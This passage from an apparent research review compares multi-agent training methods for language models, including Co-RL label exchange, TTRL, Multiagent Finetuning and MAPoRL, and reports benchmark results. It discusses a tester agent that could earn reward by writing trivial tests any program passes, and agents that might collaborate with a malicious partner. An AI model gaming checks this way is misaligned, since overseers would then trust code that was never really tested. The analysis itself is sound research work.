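| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Team, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Team, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Team, trained with the remedies | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The ReMA team scored lower than one trained agent, but with the remedies it led by 3.4 and 4.4 points. Two of the seven tests have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others. Without those two tests, the team's lead is about 2.5 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger.

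### The agents become alike

Agents can also lose their independence, even when each does its share of the work, if they all learn from the same successful answers, because those answers tend to use similar methods.

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own debates. Three agents debated 500 questions, and the majority answer to each served as its label, so the researchers needed no answer key. In the simplest version, one model was trained on every answer that matched the label and then acted as all three agents in the next debate. Its accuracy on competition maths peaked after one round of this training and then fell.

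The researchers checked for a loss of diversity by measuring the probability that one agent assigned to the other agents' text. They also compared the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On both measures, the single model's responses became more alike from round to round.

Their remedy is to train six separate models from the same starting point, three to write first answers and three to act as critics. Each writer learns only from its own answers that match the label. Each critic learns from debates in which it corrected an early mistake and from debates in which it kept a good answer throughout. Between the first and fifth rounds of training, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 22.5% to 28.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Diversity stayed level on one measure and increased on the other.

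It's less clear that diversity caused the improvement. Both measures describe the text, and two agents can word their solutions differently while making the same mistake. The researchers also tested a team of three separate writers without trained critics. Across four models and three sets of questions, it scored about 0.8 points lower on average than a single trained model that played every part. Much of the gain therefore seems to have depended on training the critics.

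### Agents that reward each other for agreeing

Models can supply each other's training labels when no answer key exists, but the reward then measures agreement, which can rise while accuracy falls. Developers can detect this by keeping some questions with known answers and checking whether accuracy on them rises with the reward.

A single model can already train itself this way using TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning). The model answers each question several times, treats its most common answer as correct, and gets a reward for each answer that matches. If its most common answer in the accounts example is rising wages rather than the write-down, TTRL will reward every attempt that gives wages as the cause, so the model will make the mistake more and more often.

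Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, take the labels from a different model. One training step works like this:

1. Two models each answer every problem in a batch 12 times.
2. The most common answer from each model becomes the label for the other.
3. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The software updates each model separately, using GRPO.

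The models share no weights and exchange no messages. After training, each can work alone.

A theorem in the paper describes when this helps. It treats one question in isolation, lumps all wrong answers together, and assumes that both models learn at the same speed. Let *p* be the chance that a model answers correctly. With self-labelling, *p* goes to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below. When two models exchange labels, both end up right if

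*p*ᴬ + *p*ᴮ > 1

and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. The model that tends to be right must therefore be surer of its answer than the other model is of its mistake.

| Chances at the start | Result of self-labelling | Result of exchanging labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One model right | Both right |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | One model right | Both wrong |

Yang and colleagues point to cases like the one in the top row and prove that exchanging labels makes both models right from a wider range of starting points. However, exchanging labels also makes both wrong from a wider range, and if the starting chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gains and losses cancel and average accuracy is the same as with self-labelling. The theorem is therefore a reason to exchange labels only if models tend to be surer when they are right.

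The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained on competition maths problems and tested on seven benchmarks in maths, coding and science. For the main results, they paired a Qwen model with a Llama model and gave one of them a rephrased version of each problem. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Exchanged labels | Trained with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
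| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Exchanging labels beat the best of four self-labelling methods by 0.8 to 2.0 points. For all four models, it also beat training with an answer key, but only by 0.4 to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

The method also worked when one model was clearly weaker. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.4 after exchanging labels with Qwen2.5-3B. When the smaller model supplied labels but didn't learn, the larger one reached only 55.8.

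TTRL's main weakness appeared later in training. Its labels for Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate and the model's accuracy collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B declined steadily. By the end, both models were about 22 points behind their Co-RL versions on 500 competition problems. The gap in the benchmark averages is much smaller, so the TTRL scores there probably come from before the collapse. Stopping early would avoid much of the damage, but a developer needs questions with known answers to tell when to stop. On one training set, TTRL lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, from 51.9 to 48.0, while exchanging labels raised it to 54.4.

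The two models still disagreed on many problems when training ended. Their most common answers matched on 79.8% of problems for two copies of one model, 68.4% for models from different families, and 60.4% when one of the different models also saw rephrased problems. Part of the gap between same-model and different-model pairs existed before training, when exactly one model of the pair Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was right on 29.4% of problems, compared with 19.0% for two runs of Qwen2.5-7B. Because the models share no weights, only the rewards push them toward the same answers. The theorem predicts that they would eventually agree on every question, so training, which lasted two passes through the problems, may have ended before they could.

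Across 12 runs, lower agreement between models was associated with larger gains over TTRL. This supports using different models, but disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because when two models give different answers to a maths problem, at least one is wrong.

Training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues also compared methods using equal compute. They trained the same two models separately with TTRL and allowed each method eight answers per test question. When the two models voted together, those that had exchanged labels scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than those trained separately. For the larger text models, though, eight answers from the trained Qwen alone did slightly better than a joint vote with Llama (73.0 against 72.3).

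### A checker trained with the agent it checks

A writer and a checker can also learn to agree even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a coder and a tester both get a reward whenever the code passes the tests. The tester can get the reward every time by writing tests that any program would pass. The critic agents trained by Subramaniam and colleagues face a similar risk, because they learn from the majority answer and so learn to accept any mistake that most of the team makes.

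In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a coder and a tester with rewards based on outside evidence. The coder's reward depends on how well its program does on trusted tests. The tester's own reward depends on whether a program known to be correct passes the tests it wrote. This discourages faulty tests, but a trivial test still earns this reward in full. Both agents also share a reward for the final program, which gives the tester some reason to write useful tests. A more direct remedy would be to check that the tests also reject programs with known faults. The risk of trivial tests follows from the incentives, and these studies don't measure how often testers write them.

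Even a fixed marking program can mislead a team if its errors cluster. It might, for instance, reject √27 because the answer key gives 3√3. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, and developers hope that occasional marking errors will average out. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, September 2026) tested this on 24,998 groups of eight Qwen2.5-1.5B answers to maths questions. The correlation between marking errors within a group was 0.53, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, eight answers carry as much information about these errors as 1.7 independent ones.

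The correlation was near zero for answers that contained units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and nearly 0.7 for square roots. Answers to the same question often take the same form, so a program that can't read that form gets them all wrong. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain some of the correlation, but Xin did not separate their effect from that of form.

The model learns nothing from a group in which the program rejects all eight answers. A group in which it accepts some and rejects others can do more harm, because the model may learn to prefer one way of writing a correct answer. Xin recalculated the advantages under four sets of marking rules, without training a model on any of them. Switching between two sets reversed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. This suggests that the effect on training is small, though the rules may share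 errors that adding more marking programs of the same kind would not remove.

### Agents that work only with their training partners

Agents that always train together are not rewarded for working with other agents. A solver and a checker might settle on a shorthand that a new checker would misread. Researchers can detect this by replacing one member with an outside agent and measuring how far the team's score falls.

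Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, use a small mathematical game to show how an agent's partner affects what it learns. Their formula for the simplest case fits a game with two rounds. Suppose working alone pays 0.5 per round and collaborating pays 0.2, but if both agents collaborate in the first round, each gets 1 in the second. An agent that works alone throughout gets 1 in total. If its partner collaborates with probability π, an agent that starts by collaborating expects

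0.2 + π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0.5 = 0.7 + 0.5π.

Collaboration is worthwhile only if π is at least 0.6. In simulations of a longer game, an agent avoided collaborating when its partner collaborated at a fixed rate of 50% to 70%. Two agents that learned together collaborated much more.

In *Large Language Models over Networks*, a review of the field, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work that cooperation emerges only when all agents train at once. This conclusion is too strong because it comes from a game in which each agent maximises its own payoff, and acting alone gives a higher payoff in the short run. An agent rewarded for the team's result has a different incentive.

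*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) trained only one agent in a team, Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept its three larger partners fixed. The goal was to reward the agent for what it adds, which is the team's score with the agent minus the score without it. For a given question, the score without the agent is the same in every attempt. GRPO subtracts the average reward over those attempts, so this score cancels out. Developers can therefore reward the team's score and never run the team without the agent.

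Training the agent on the team's result improved the team's score on eight tasks by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points, depending on which of three ways of combining the models was used. This was about three times the gain from the best of five other methods. The team did no worse than before training in any of the 24 combinations of task and way of combining the models. Training the agent on its own answers sometimes made it better alone but made the team worse.

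The improvement also carried over to new tasks, new ways of combining the models, and new partners, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is the most direct evidence here that a trained agent needn't depend on its original partners. Training with three different models may have helped. Agents that all adapt to each other could depend more on their training partners. Yuan and colleagues argue that cooperation with unfamiliar partners is now the more pressing goal.

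### Does a trained team beat one trained model?

Training usually improves a team, but it also improves a single model, so the useful comparison is between a trained team and a trained single model, ideally with the same resources for training and use.

| Study | Models | Trained comparison | Team's lead | Were resources equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | One model | −3.1 and −0.8 points with ReMA, +3.4 and +4.4 with remedies | No, the team takes several turns |
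| Subramaniam and colleagues | Three models of 4B to 8B, and GPT-3.5 | One model in every part of the debate | 0.6 to 5.0 points | Similar in use, but six models trained instead of one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | One model | From 14–47% to 96–99.5% on planning | Same number of turns, but every agent acts in each turn |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of 2B to 8B | The same two models, trained separately | 2.0 to 3.1 points | Yes |

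Multiagent Finetuning led in all 12 comparisons. Each maths score has a standard error of around 2 points, so the consistency of the lead is more convincing than its size in any single comparison. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs substantially more resources to train and run.

The much larger gains on planning come from Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO. GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, but after the first turn of a conversation every attempt has its own history, so no two messages respond to the same text. AT-GRPO therefore has each agent write four alternative messages at every turn, compares their rewards, and continues from the best one.

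A few extra calls cannot explain a gap of around 50 points or more. But part of the advantage comes from the design of the team, because the researchers built a separate workflow for each type of task and the teams beat a single agent even before training. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which limits how much a single agent can do in one call. The gains were smaller on coding, averaging 3.9% to 7.6%, and on maths, averaging 9.0% to 17.9%.

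MAPoRL is harder to judge because Park and colleagues mainly compare trained teams with untrained ones. They trained small models, mostly the 3.4-billion-parameter Phi-3, to debate, using rewards from a separate model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Teams trained on a language task scored 72.0% on school maths after three rounds, while untrained teams scored 64.0%. Both had scored 67.7% before any discussion. The trained models did no better than before when they answered alone (60.4% and 61.1%, compared with 60.9%), so they had learned to use earlier answers rather than to do maths better.

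That is good evidence that training can make debate useful, but it doesn't show that the gain depends on training models together. A single model trained to revise its own answers might improve as much, and the main experiments don't test this. In a 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, MAPoRL raised a small Qwen model's average on seven benchmarks from 56.9 to 58.2. TTRL, which trains one model on its own labels, also reached 58.2.

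Multiagent Finetuning also looks less impressive in later work. Feng and colleagues compared it with 11 other ways of combining models, using five groups of models and 12 sets of questions. Plain debate, which involves no training, was one of the two methods that most often came first. Multiagent Finetuning was not among the four methods they single out for often finishing in the top three.

These results suggest that joint training often adds a few points over training one model, and occasionally much more on tasks that suit a team. Only Yang and colleagues compared the two with equal resources for both training and use, and their models work together on an answer only in the final vote. Apart from Feng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter agent and GPT-3.5, the trained models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the gains may differ for the models people now use.

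The main results also show little about reliability. Zhang and colleagues report that their team's advantage over ReMA grows when each system gets many attempts at a problem and needs only one success, but this doesn't show that the team succeeds every time. Park and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, finding that trained agents abandon correct answers less often during a debate. They also warn that agents trained to collaborate might collaborate with a malicious one. A developer could test for this by planting the same faulty agent in a team before and after joint training.
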